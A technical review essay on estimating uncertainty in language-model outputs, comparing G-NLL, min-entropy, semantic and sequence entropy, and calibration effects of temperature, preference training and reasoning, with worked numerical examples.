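Estimating entropy requires many sampled replies, whereas G-NLL requires only the greedy one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives both from the same framework, which gives G-NLL a justification that earlier uses of it lacked.

The framework uses proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probabilities minimizes the forecaster's average penalty. A model's uncertainty can then be measured as the average penalty it would receive if its own distribution were the true one. Aichberger and colleagues treat this as the aleatoric part, and the extra penalty from not knowing the true model as the epistemic part.

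The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by −ln p(y), where y is the outcome. By the calculation above, the average penalty under the model's own distribution is the entropy of that distribution.

The zero-one loss is cruder. It looks only at the string that the forecast ranks highest, y*, and the penalty is 0 if the outcome is y* and 1 if it is anything else. The average penalty is the total probability of all the other strings:

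expected zero-one loss = 1 − p(y*)

Two forecasts that rank the same string first get the same score under this rule, even if one is more confident than the other. The rule is proper, but it does not reward getting the rest of the distribution right.

The formula that Aichberger and colleagues give for the rule contains an error. It sets the penalty to 1 − p(y) when the outcome is the most probable string, y*, and to zero otherwise, so the average penalty is p(y*) × (1 − p(y*)). This would give the same uncertainty, 0.09, to a model whose most probable string has a probability of 0.9 and to one whose most probable string has a probability of 0.1. The error does not affect their conclusion, because the result they go on to use follows from the ordinary zero-one loss.

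Since 1 − p(y*) and −ln p(y*) always rank replies in the same order, either can serve as the score, and the logarithm is easier to compute for long strings. The remaining difficulty is finding y*, because there are far too many strings to check. G-NLL uses the greedy reply in its place:

G-NLL = −Σ ln (highest next-token probability at each step) ≈ −ln p(y*)

Information theorists call −ln p(y*) the min-entropy. It can never exceed the entropy, because the entropy is an average of NLLs and the min-entropy is the smallest of them. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the min-entropy is 0.69. The gap can be much wider. If one string has a probability of 0.5 and a million others share the rest equally, the min-entropy is still 0.69 nats, but the entropy is 7.60. Min-entropy therefore doesn't distinguish this distribution from one split equally between two replies.

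The bound applies to the most probable string, which greedy decoding can miss, as it did in the Australian example. G-NLL is never below the min-entropy and can exceed the entropy.

### Why the most probable string is easier to estimate

Aichberger and colleagues' main argument for min-entropy is practical. They calculate how many sampled replies are enough to estimate each quantity to within ε nats, with a probability of failure of at most δ. If the replies come directly from the model's own distribution, the sufficient numbers are:

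min-entropy: N ≥ ln(1/δ) / P

entropy: N ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

P is the total probability of all strings whose NLL is within ε of the lowest, and b − a is the range of log-probabilities over all possible strings. Estimating min-entropy takes only one draw within ε of the lowest NLL, because the estimate is the lowest NLL found. The entropy estimate is an average over all draws, so a rare string with a huge NLL can shift it.

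For an error of half a nat and a 5% chance of failure, 6 samples are enough to estimate the min-entropy if the near-best strings have a total probability of 0.5. For the entropy, the formula gives about 2,950 samples if log-probabilities range over 20 nats. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer samples may be enough. The min-entropy's advantage depends on the reply being short or predictable. In a long answer with many possible wordings, the near-best strings might have a total probability of only 0.001, and the min-entropy would then need about 3,000 samples too.

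G-NLL doesn't use sampling, so these formulas do not apply to it. To test it, Aichberger and colleagues ran a simulation small enough to check every string, with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and replies of two to four tokens. Greedy decoding found the most probable string in all but one setting. In that setting, beam search found it by keeping the two best partial replies at each step. Estimates of the entropy varied considerably, even with many samples.

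The simulated replies were much shorter than a sentence, and the researchers drew the token probabilities so that two tokens usually had most of the probability at each step. This setup fits short factual answers better than paragraphs. On real questions, G-NLL did slightly better on average than several measures that use ten samples. That result is evidence about how well G-NLL detects wrong answers, but it does not show that the errors it detects come from chance rather than ignorance.

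### What the label assumes

Both single-model decompositions assume that the model family includes a model that matches the true distribution. Aichberger and colleagues call this assumption common and usually necessary. The assumption is doubtful for language models, because their error keeps falling as they get larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that if no model of a given size can match the true distribution, comparing models of that size will miss part of the error.

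Treating a model's entropy as a fact about the subject also assumes that the model's distribution is close to the true one. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution and epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's. For example, if a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 on a fair coin, its entropy is 0.33 nats, but the aleatoric uncertainty of the toss under this definition is 0.69 nats.

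Finally, the exact string has to be the outcome that matters. Of the four prompts below, the coin toss meets all these assumptions, and the other three fail them in different ways. Suppose the model gives the two replies to each prompt equal probability.

| Prompt | Two equally probable replies | Source of the uncertainty | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin. | Heads / Tails | Chance | Nothing |
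| What is the capital of Georgia? | Atlanta / Tbilisi | An ambiguous question | Specifying the state or the country |
| When was the Battle of Waterloo? | 1815 / 1814 | A half-remembered fact | Better training or a history book |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris / It's Paris | Wording | A fixed format for answers |

In every row, the sequence NLL of either reply, the sequence entropy and the min-entropy all equal ln 2, or 0.69 nats (1 bit), so none of these scores can distinguish the cases. Dentan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about token entropy.

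Part of the disagreement is about what "aleatoric" means. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains the term with a fair coin, a sense that fits only the first row. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same broader sense as Xia and colleagues, which also covers the Georgia question and arguably the wording of the Paris reply. Aichberger and colleagues define it more broadly still, as the randomness of generating text with a given model. That definition covers all four rows, including the date of Waterloo, because the model would write 1814 half the time.

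Entropy is aleatoric under that last definition, but the label describes only how the software will behave if someone runs it again. A reader who takes "aleatoric" to mean random like a coin toss will conclude that more training could not help, which is wrong in the Waterloo example.

### Scoring text that the model did not write

The argument so far applies to replies that the model generated. If the text comes from somewhere else, such as a human author, its average NLL is a cross-entropy, which includes the model's error. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' notation, p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's:

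average NLL of real text = entropy(p) + KL(p, q)

When the model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 scores a long record of fair coin tosses, the average NLL is 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the coin's randomness and 0.51 from the model's error. When the same model scores tosses it generated itself, the average is 0.33 nats. The first average is higher than the coin's entropy of 0.69 nats and the second is lower, and the part due to the coin can't be worked out from either average alone.

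Nobody can observe the entropy of real text directly. For recent web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.32 nats per byte as a lower bound on any model's loss, and they repeat their calculations for values from 0.26 to 0.33.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated model's average NLL on real text equals its own average entropy. Even then, the entropy is not purely aleatoric. Their example is a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language. That model is perfectly calibrated but uses none of the information in the context. Similarly, a model that gave 50–50 odds on every question in a balanced true-or-false quiz would be calibrated, and its entropy of 0.69 nats per question would be entirely epistemic.

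*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (Liu, Benjamin and Zador, 2025) compares two scores with separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For each token in reference responses from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, the scores are the NLL the model gave to the reference token (its loss) and the entropy of the model's prediction.

They imitated a set of different models by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, and ran each model 100 times with a dropout rate of 10%. They used the average entropy over those runs to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

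Loss correlated more strongly with the epistemic estimate than entropy did, while entropy had the stronger correlation with the aleatoric estimate. The equation for real text predicts this, because loss includes the model's error. Liu and colleagues state which correlations were stronger but show the size of the differences only in a plot.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. When models were trained on only a quarter of the tokens, choosing those with the highest loss consistently beat ordinary training on a test of similar instructions. No other selection method did, including choosing the tokens with the highest entropy. The high-loss tokens seem to have contained more of what the models could still learn, although the models trained on them did worse on other kinds of task.

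The correlations are weaker support for calling entropy aleatoric than they may seem. The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of slightly perturbed copies of the same model, so it was bound to resemble that model's entropy. The copies also share most of the original's errors, and the method counts uncertainty from shared errors as aleatoric. Disagreement between the copies rises with the dropout rate, and it varies between models partly because some have dropout in more places than others. Most importantly, the study measures loss on reference text, whereas people use the NLL of a model's own reply to decide whether to trust an answer.

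### Coins, dice and cards

Games of chance allow a more direct test, because the right amount of aleatoric uncertainty is known in advance. Toney-Wails and Wails (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts about random events, including tossing a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. Each prompt asked for only the result, and a second version added a word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The researchers collected five replies to each version and compared the token probabilities with the true odds.

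Every reply was a possible outcome, but the models' probabilities were far from the true odds. Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin tosses, with a probability of almost exactly 1, and answered "4" for every die roll. This table shows the entropy in bits for five of the prompts, in the version that asked for a fair or random choice.

| Prompt | True entropy | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
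| Coin | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Die | 2.58 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Roulette wheel | 5.25 | 3.34 | 2.1 |
| Shakespeare play | 5.29 | 2.98 | 1.1 |
| Playing card | 5.70 | 3.49 | 0.06 |

Asking for a random choice sometimes helped. For the Shakespeare play, it raised GPT-4.1's entropy from 0.89 to 2.98 bits. It could also make matters worse. For the playing card, DeepSeek's entropy fell from 0.29 to 0.06 bits, and it picked the seven of hearts every time. Both models could describe the correct odds, DeepSeek in the reasoning it gave with its replies in early trials and GPT-4.1 in follow-up chats. Their failure to sample from the right distribution was therefore not due to a lack of knowledge about coins or cards.

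The coin example contradicts the usual reading of the score as aleatoric uncertainty. A fair toss is as uncertain as anything with two outcomes can be, yet the NLL of "heads" is close to zero. The low NLL correctly describes the model, which will almost certainly write "heads" again.

The study is small, and its entropy measurements call for some caution. The companies' interfaces returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so the researchers grouped the rest together. When an answer took several tokens, they could see only the alternatives at each step of the answer the model generated. Both limits make the measured entropy too low, but neither could explain the coin result.

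Some of the target probabilities are questionable too. For a dart thrown at a map, the researchers treated every country as equally likely, although a dart is much more likely to hit Russia than Malta. There is also a problem with the recorded probabilities. When the prompt left out the word "fair", DeepSeek rolled a 4 all five times, but the average recorded probability of its chosen token was only 0.3. That would happen by chance at most about once in 400 tries, so the recorded figure may not be the probability of the answer itself.

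Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in a larger study, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, and then reduced it. They asked twelve open models, with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, for a single random number from a named distribution. They repeated each request 1,000 times at a temperature of 1 and measured how far the distribution of the replies was from the named one.

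They then trained each model briefly on 24 types of distribution and tested it on 12 others, including a coin with a stated bias. The typical error fell by a median factor of two to four. One of the two training methods took only 189 steps. After training, most models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

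The probabilities a model gives to heads and tails thus depend heavily on its training. Baldelli and colleagues point out that neither pretraining nor the later stages do much to make those probabilities match the odds in a request like this.

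## How much of the likelihood is wording and how much is meaning

In the table of four prompts, the Waterloo and France questions had the same sequence entropy, 0.69 nats, although the model was unsure of a fact in one case and only of its phrasing in the other. The chain rule of probability splits the NLL of any reply into one amount for what the reply means and another for how the model worded it. We could calculate both amounts exactly if we knew the probability of every possible reply. For real text nobody does, so attempts to measure the two amounts have to do without those probabilities.

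### Splitting the NLL

Suppose that every string s, given as a reply to a particular question, has exactly one meaning, m. Let p(m) be the total probability of all the strings with that meaning. The model can only write s by expressing m in those particular words, so

p(s) = p(m) × p(s given m)

−ln p(s) = −ln p(m) − ln p(s given m)

The left side of the second line is the sequence NLL. The first term on the right is the NLL of the meaning, and the last is the NLL of that wording once the meaning is fixed. Averaging over replies sampled from the model turns each term into an entropy:

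sequence entropy = semantic entropy + wording entropy

The proof is just as short in terms of entropies. With S for the string and M for its meaning, the chain rule counts their joint entropy in either order:

H(S) + H(M given S) = H(M) + H(S given M)

A string settles its own meaning, so H(M given S) is zero and the identity follows.

The France example illustrates the split. It is adapted from Kuhn and colleagues, whose version has "London" as the third reply instead of "Rome". The figures below are in nats, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

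| Reply | Probability | Sequence NLL | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| London | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

About two-thirds of the entropy here comes from wording. Kuhn and colleagues compare this with a second case that has the same probabilities but "Rome" as the middle reply. The entropy over strings is still 0.94 nats, but now all of it is uncertainty about meaning. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) makes the same contrast with two models, one that names random cities and one that paraphrases "It is Paris".

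The assumption that each string has one meaning may not always hold. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) includes it in the definition of semantic entropy by making meaning a function of the string and the prompt. Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, call it the "single meaning approximation". They point out that "I hate you" can mean anything from hate to love, and assume that the context determines which. Where it doesn't, H(M given S) is above zero. For example, if a model always replies "at the bank", there is no uncertainty about its words, but a reader may be unable to tell whether "bank" means the side of a river or a business.

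The split also depends on how finely we divide meanings. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases carry different amounts of information, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. The identity holds for any grouping, even when those probabilities are unequal. But a strict judge who put "Paris" and "It's Paris" in separate classes would move all 0.62 nats from wording to meaning, leaving the total at 0.94.

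*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this effect in multiple-choice tests before semantic entropy had a name. Strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they express the same concept. If only one of them is listed as an option, the other's probability isn't counted, and a wrong option can score highest. The paper's correction reweights each option by how likely it is in that kind of task generally.

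*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss for each option as the probability of its meaning class minus the probability of the listed string. For "Paris" that is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. The paper also shows that the loss cannot change which option ranks first if the unlisted strings have less total probability than the gap between the two leading options. If "Paris" and "London" are the listed options, the Paris table narrowly fails this condition, because both numbers are 0.4. If the unlisted reply had meant London, the two cities would have tied at 0.5.

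### When the order of two questions reverses

Wording entropy cannot be negative, so semantic entropy cannot exceed sequence entropy. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) proves this inequality from the general rule that a function of a random variable cannot have more entropy than the variable. The two entropies are equal only if no two possible replies share a meaning. The inequality is guaranteed only if both entropies come from the same sampling distribution. Semantic entropy at a temperature of 1 can easily exceed sequence entropy at 0.1, and it can also exceed sequence entropy divided by length.

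A reply's exact wording is never more probable than its meaning, so its sequence NLL is at least as high as the NLL of its meaning. If a reply has a sequence NLL of 0.11, its probability is about 0.9, and at least about 90% of new samples at the same temperature should have the same meaning. A very low sequence NLL is therefore good evidence that the model would give the same answer again, although the answer may still be wrong. A high sequence NLL is harder to interpret, because it may only be due to there being many ways to word the same answer.

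For ranking questions, what matters is how much wording entropy varies between them. If it were 0.6 nats for every question, sequence entropy and semantic entropy would put the questions in the same order and have the same AUROC, though a threshold would have to move by 0.6. The trouble starts when some questions invite many phrasings and others only one. Suppose a model has these replies to two questions:

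- **Who wrote Hamlet?** Four different sentences naming Shakespeare, each with probability 0.24, and one naming Marlowe, with probability 0.04.
- **In what year was the Battle of Waterloo? Reply with the year only.** "1815" with probability 0.6 and "1814" with probability 0.4.

| Question | Sequence entropy | Semantic entropy | Wording entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| Waterloo | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

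Sequence entropy is higher for the Hamlet question, but semantic entropy is higher for the Waterloo question. The NLLs of single replies mislead in the same way. Each Shakespeare sentence has an NLL of 1.43 nats, and the wrong year, 1814, has an NLL of 0.92. A system that sent every reply above 1 nat for human review would therefore send the correct Shakespeare replies but not the wrong year.

Asking only for the year removed the wording entropy from the second question. For this reason, token-level negative log-likelihood is best suited to one-word answers, provided that the model does not open with "The", as it might in the Australian example. Kuhn and colleagues' results hint that the kind of question matters. Dividing by length made no difference on TriviaQA, which has short reference answers, but had a large effect on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, where reference answers vary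 more in length.

The wording of the prompt can also shift this split. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model assesses a patient and "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" amount to the same recommendation. One prompt gives the phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and another with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The NLL of "urgent review" rises from 0.80 to 1.61 nats, while the NLL of the shared meaning stays at 0.51. In Dixon's experiments, estimates based on grouped phrases were largely stable when he paraphrased the prompt, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

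### How a low score can accompany disagreement

A low sequence NLL is no longer reassuring once it is averaged over tokens. For example, a 40-token answer about Waterloo might have 39 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each and a year with a probability of 0.5, with the remaining 0.5 on a different year. The sequence NLL is 0.73 nats, nearly all of it from the year, but the mean NLL is 0.018. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative at 0.1 has a mean NLL of 0.11, so the Waterloo answer looks almost six times as certain by this measure. However, if the other 39 tokens do not affect the meaning, the Waterloo answer has the higher semantic entropy, at 0.69 nats compared with 0.33 for the one-word answer.

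Such lopsided replies are common, at least when models reason step by step. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that about half the tokens in such text had an entropy below 0.01, while only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Many of the low-entropy tokens were word endings, bits of code or parts of mathematical expressions. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same skew in two collections of mathematical solutions, where only the top 0.5% of tokens had an entropy above about 1.6. Most of the tokens that go into an average over such text are therefore highly predictable.

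Scoring only the greedy reply shares min-entropy's weakness of ignoring how the rest of the probability is distributed. Suppose greedy decoding gives "Canberra" with a probability of 0.5. The semantic entropy is zero if the other half goes to other ways of saying Canberra, 0.69 nats if it goes to "Sydney", and 2.19 nats if 20 other cities share it equally. G-NLL is 0.69 nats in all three cases.

A single random sample can be just as misleading in the last case. Half the time the model will write "Canberra", and the user will see a score of 0.69 nats but none of the 20 other answers.

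Adding up the full token entropies along one reply recovers some of what a single NLL misses, but it leaves out choices that arise only in other possible replies, as Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) explain in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*. They picture all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. Suppose "foo" and "bar" each have probability 0.49 of being the first token. For a reply that starts with "foo", the total includes the entropy of that first choice but not the entropy of any choice that would have followed "bar".

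Even with one-word answers, NLL and sampled answers can suggest different levels of uncertainty if they are taken at different temperatures. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the NLL of "Canberra" is only 0.02 nats, yet about 40% of answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would be "Sydney". Herbold and Lemmerich say that, for measuring uncertainty, changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model.

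### Measuring the split in spoken stories

Sivan and Tsodyks tried to measure the two parts in real speech. They used 20 personal stories recorded by the linguist William Labov. Labov had divided the stories into 1,132 clauses, counting each main clause and its dependent clauses as one. Each story had between 12 and 191 clauses.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each clause given the story so far. The negative log-likelihood averaged about 40 bits, or 28 nats, per clause. A clause had about 45 characters, so the average was about 0.9 bits per character, close to the 1 bit that Claude Shannon estimated for printed English by asking people to guess the next letter.

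Finding the probability of a clause's meaning directly would have meant adding up every possible way of phrasing it. Sivan and Tsodyks estimated the wording part instead and subtracted it:

1. GPT-4 rewrote each story clause by clause, with different words and the same meaning.
2. Llama received a note that two texts told the same story in different words, followed by the rewritten story and then the original.
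3. The NLL of each original clause in this setting served as its wording information, since the rewritten story had already given away what happens.

In one story, a boy scout gets into trouble in a swimming race. The clause "And going down the third time I caught cramps" had an NLL of 38.3 bits in the ordinary setting and 24.4 bits when it followed a paraphrase ("On the third round, I was hit with cramps"), so 24.4 bits count as wording and the other 13.9 as meaning. The next clause, in which he starts yelling for help, had 14.0 bits of wording and 11.2 of meaning.

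Across the stories, meaning averaged about 20 bits per clause, roughly half the total. Individual clauses ranged from about zero to about 100 bits. A journal version, *Information rate of meaningful communication*, appeared in 2025.

Fourteen clauses had negative estimates, between −3 and 0 bits. The true NLL of a meaning cannot be negative, because a probability cannot exceed 1. But the estimate is the difference between two NLLs from different prompts, and it falls below 0 when the rewritten story makes an original clause less probable. One possible cause is style, since GPT-4's versions were formal and tidy ("Hence, we were engaged in the 50-yard sprint"), whereas the speakers hesitated, repeated themselves and used dialect.

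Errors in the paraphrase also distort the split between wording and meaning. GPT-4 misinterpreted the swimming race as a running race, so the scout's "I started going down" became an unexplained "I began to sink". Any meaning the paraphrase loses is counted as wording. Some wording may also be counted as meaning, since the paraphrase kept some of the original words, such as "cramps", and Llama may have assigned these a higher probability partly because they had just appeared in the paraphrase.

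Sivan and Tsodyks checked the estimates by looking for clauses that were easy to guess, which ought to carry little information. From a sample of 535 clauses, GPT-4o guessed the meaning of 31 at the first attempt. Some of the stories might have been in its training data, so they also asked 13 people to guess, and at least one person succeeded on 23 of the 31. Most of those 23 clauses had estimates near zero. Sivan and Tsodyks accept that the estimates for three of them were wrong, because they were between 10 and 12 bits, which would put the chance of guessing each clause at one in a thousand or less.

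The averages were more stable than the individual estimates. With a second paraphrase, estimates above 12 bits fell by 7% on average, with a standard deviation of 13%. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion one changed the larger estimates by 1% on average, but with a standard deviation of 21%. Base and post-trained versions of the smaller model also agreed closely on average. "About half" is therefore a fair description of these stories as a group, but it is unreliable for any single clause.

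Halving a chatbot's NLL would not give a sound estimate of its uncertainty about meaning when it answers questions. People told these stories and a model scored them, so the 40 bits include the model's error in predicting human speech. A question also limits the content of a reply far more than the first half of a story limits the second. Much of the 20 bits of meaning comes from what the speaker chooses to tell next, which need not involve any doubt about the facts.

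That last problem can also arise with a model's own text. In a biography, a sentence giving a birthplace and a sentence naming a prize can both be true and still belong to different meaning classes. Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording but still counts the uncertainty about which of those sentences to write, which Fadeeva and colleagues designed CCP to ignore. This matters less for short factual questions, because the question already determines which fact the answer should give.

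### Later measurements

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, might seem to put the share of meaning much higher. In this study, language models divided stories into a few coherent chunks, then divided each chunk again, and so on down to single tokens. The chunk sizes resembled those from a simple random process that splits a text into at most four pieces at each step. That process has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, almost the same as Llama-3.3-70B's average NLL of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit.

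The 2.5 nats are not a share of the 2.56, because the random process describes only where chunks begin and end, not which words they contain. If it explained 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, the remaining 0.06 would have to cover the choice of every word, and a reader who knew the chunk boundaries could predict each token with a probability of about 0.94. Zhong and colleagues say that their theory does not model word choice and that the match is not a complete decomposition.

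The comparison across genres is more informative. The best-fitting number of pieces per split rose from two for AI-generated children's stories to six for modern poetry, and the average NLL rose too. This suggests that texts with a more complex organization are harder to predict, but four collections of text are weak evidence about how much of the NLL is meaning.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses semantic transfer entropy to estimate how much one speaker's words reduce the uncertainty about another's. It calculates this from conditional log-likelihoods, and explains that "semantic" refers to the language model that supplies the probabilities rather than to a theory of meaning. The score therefore still depends on wording, and a speaker who repeats the other's phrases could raise it without the two agreeing on anything.

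## What miscalibration does to the score

The examples so far took the model's probabilities at face value, but real models often give their answers probabilities well above or below the rate at which those answers are right. Calibration compares these probabilities with the facts. The correlation between NLL and semantic entropy doesn't involve the facts, because both numbers are computed from the same probabilities. The common warning that miscalibration makes NLL a poor guide to uncertainty about meaning mixes up these two comparisons.

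Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a single token, and p is the probability it assigns to the more likely answer. The NLL of that answer is −ln p, and the semantic entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both fall as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so their rank correlation across any set of questions is exactly 1. This holds even if the model is right only half the time when p is 0.99.

The Hamlet question is the reverse case. The model gives Shakespeare a total probability of 0.96 and may be right on 96% of such questions, yet each of its four Shakespeare sentences has an NLL of 1.43 nats. The score therefore still depends on wording when the model is well calibrated. Whether miscalibration separates the score from semantic entropy depends on how the distribution has changed.

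### Sharpening, saturation and uneven distortion

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three one-token answers to a question, and is calibrated, so its preferred answer is right on 60% of such questions. A temperature of one-third triples the gaps between the logits, which changes the probabilities to about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.37 nats and the NLL of the preferred answer from 0.51 to 0.12, but a system that always gives the preferred answer is still right 60% of the time. A rule that accepts answers with a probability above 80% would reject all of these preferred answers before the change and accept all of them after it, including the 40% that are wrong.

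If the same sharpening applies to every question, the ranking of questions may barely change. With two possible answers per question it doesn't change at all, because a higher p before sharpening always gives a higher p afterwards. With more answers, some questions can change places. Suppose one question has answers at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another has one answer at 0.45 and eleven at 0.05 each. The first question's top answer is more probable. Tripling the gaps between log-probabilities raises the top answers to 0.58 and 0.99, so the second question now looks much more certain.

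Sharpening can also change which meaning the model favours. Suppose it gives four different sentences naming Canberra a probability of 0.15 each and "Sydney" 0.40. Suppose also that each reply starts with a different token, which determines the rest of the reply. Canberra has 60% of the probability. At a temperature of one-third, "Sydney" has 83%, because sharpening favours the most probable string and Canberra's probability is split among four strings. In longer replies, the effect of temperature also depends on where the possible replies diverge. Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?* that lowering the temperature token by token is generally not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole replies.

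Saturation is worse, because it destroys the ranking. Suppose the top probability is 0.9 for one question and 0.6 for another. Multiplying the logit gaps by 100 brings both probabilities so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. Both NLLs are then zero, and no threshold can separate the two questions.

Miscalibration can reverse the ranking if it affects right and wrong answers differently. Suppose a model gives every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, which ranks them perfectly. If further training raises only the wrong ones to 0.95, the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) report a milder reversal on synthetic arithmetic, where mean NLL ranked wrong answers as more certain than right ones more often than not in four separate measurements. On GSM8K, a set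 of grade-school word problems, the same score did better than chance. They conclude that the reversal came from the arithmetic benchmark rather than from token probabilities in general. The score also covered the model's written working, so differences in how the model set out easy and hard sums may have contributed.

### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

Base models' next-token probabilities are typically well calibrated. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but it is less informative about a free-text reply, where the probability of the answer "Paris" is spread over many strings.

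*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration at the level of answers. It uses a "collapsing function", which takes a question and a reply and returns a class, such as "Paris". The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of the replies in its most probable class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where this confidence is 70%, the most probable class is right 70% of the time.

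Nothing in pretraining refers to classes of answers, so it is surprising that this property should ever appear. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when a certain kind of adjustment cannot lower its loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by the same factor, eᵗ, and rescales the rest, with t depending only on the semantic confidence. For questions with confidence c on which the top class is right with frequency a, the average NLL of the reference answers changes by

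change in loss = −a t + ln(c eᵗ + 1 − c)

At t = 0 the slope of this curve is c − a. If confidence and accuracy are equal, the slope is zero, and since the curve is convex, t = 0 minimizes it. If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the best t is −0.44, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the negative log-likelihood by 0.023 nats per question. The wording of the answers doesn't affect this reduction, because every wording of the top answer is multiplied by the same factor.

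The rest of the explanation is a conjecture, and the researchers prove only weaker versions of its steps. Pretraining should already have made any improvement that is easy to learn. Correcting semantic miscalibration is easy to learn if the model can tell, before writing its first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. A base model should therefore be semantically calibrated on questions it answers directly. The argument gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, or when the model must reason to reach an answer it could not have predicted.

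To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from several families, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1. They extracted the final answers to most maths problems with simple text matching, and used another language model to extract and group the rest.

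Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough to match its accuracy.

Full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as answers of one or two words. For these models, the semantic confidence from 50 samples could be used directly as the probability that an answer is right, but the NLL of a single sentence could not, because it also depends on how the answer is worded.

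### Preference training and step-by-step reasoning

Many post-trained models in the same evaluations were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. To find the stage responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained on example responses, and a version then trained further by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since training on examples still minimises NLL, while DPO doesn't penalise overconfidence. The comparison covers only one family of models, though, and under the theory a preference-trained model could still be calibrated by luck or design.

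*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how the same kind of training changes both token entropy and the variety of answers. Mean token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 in the version trained on examples, then by a further 26% to 0.776 after DPO. Liu also drew ten replies to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into one cluster for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after training on examples, and 4.0% after DPO.

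The size of this effect depends heavily on the training. The post-trained Qwen3-14B gave ten replies that all fell into one cluster for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for its base version. A model from another DPO-based recipe, Tulu 3, did so for only 0.5%. The size also depends on the clustering rule. On the full set of 790 questions, Liu's main model gave replies that all fell into one cluster for 40% of questions when they were grouped by shared pairs of letters, and for 79% when they were grouped by embedding similarity. These percentages measure how often a model repeats itself, and the repeated answer may be correct.

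The collapse matters more to the link between the two scores than the overconfidence does. When all ten replies to a question share a cluster, the estimated semantic entropy is zero, while the token entropies still vary from question to question. Semantic entropy therefore can't distinguish among these questions, even though it takes more compute.

Reasoning causes a different problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its lead was often modest. If 30 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes, the semantic confidence is 0.6, even though the most common answer is right. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

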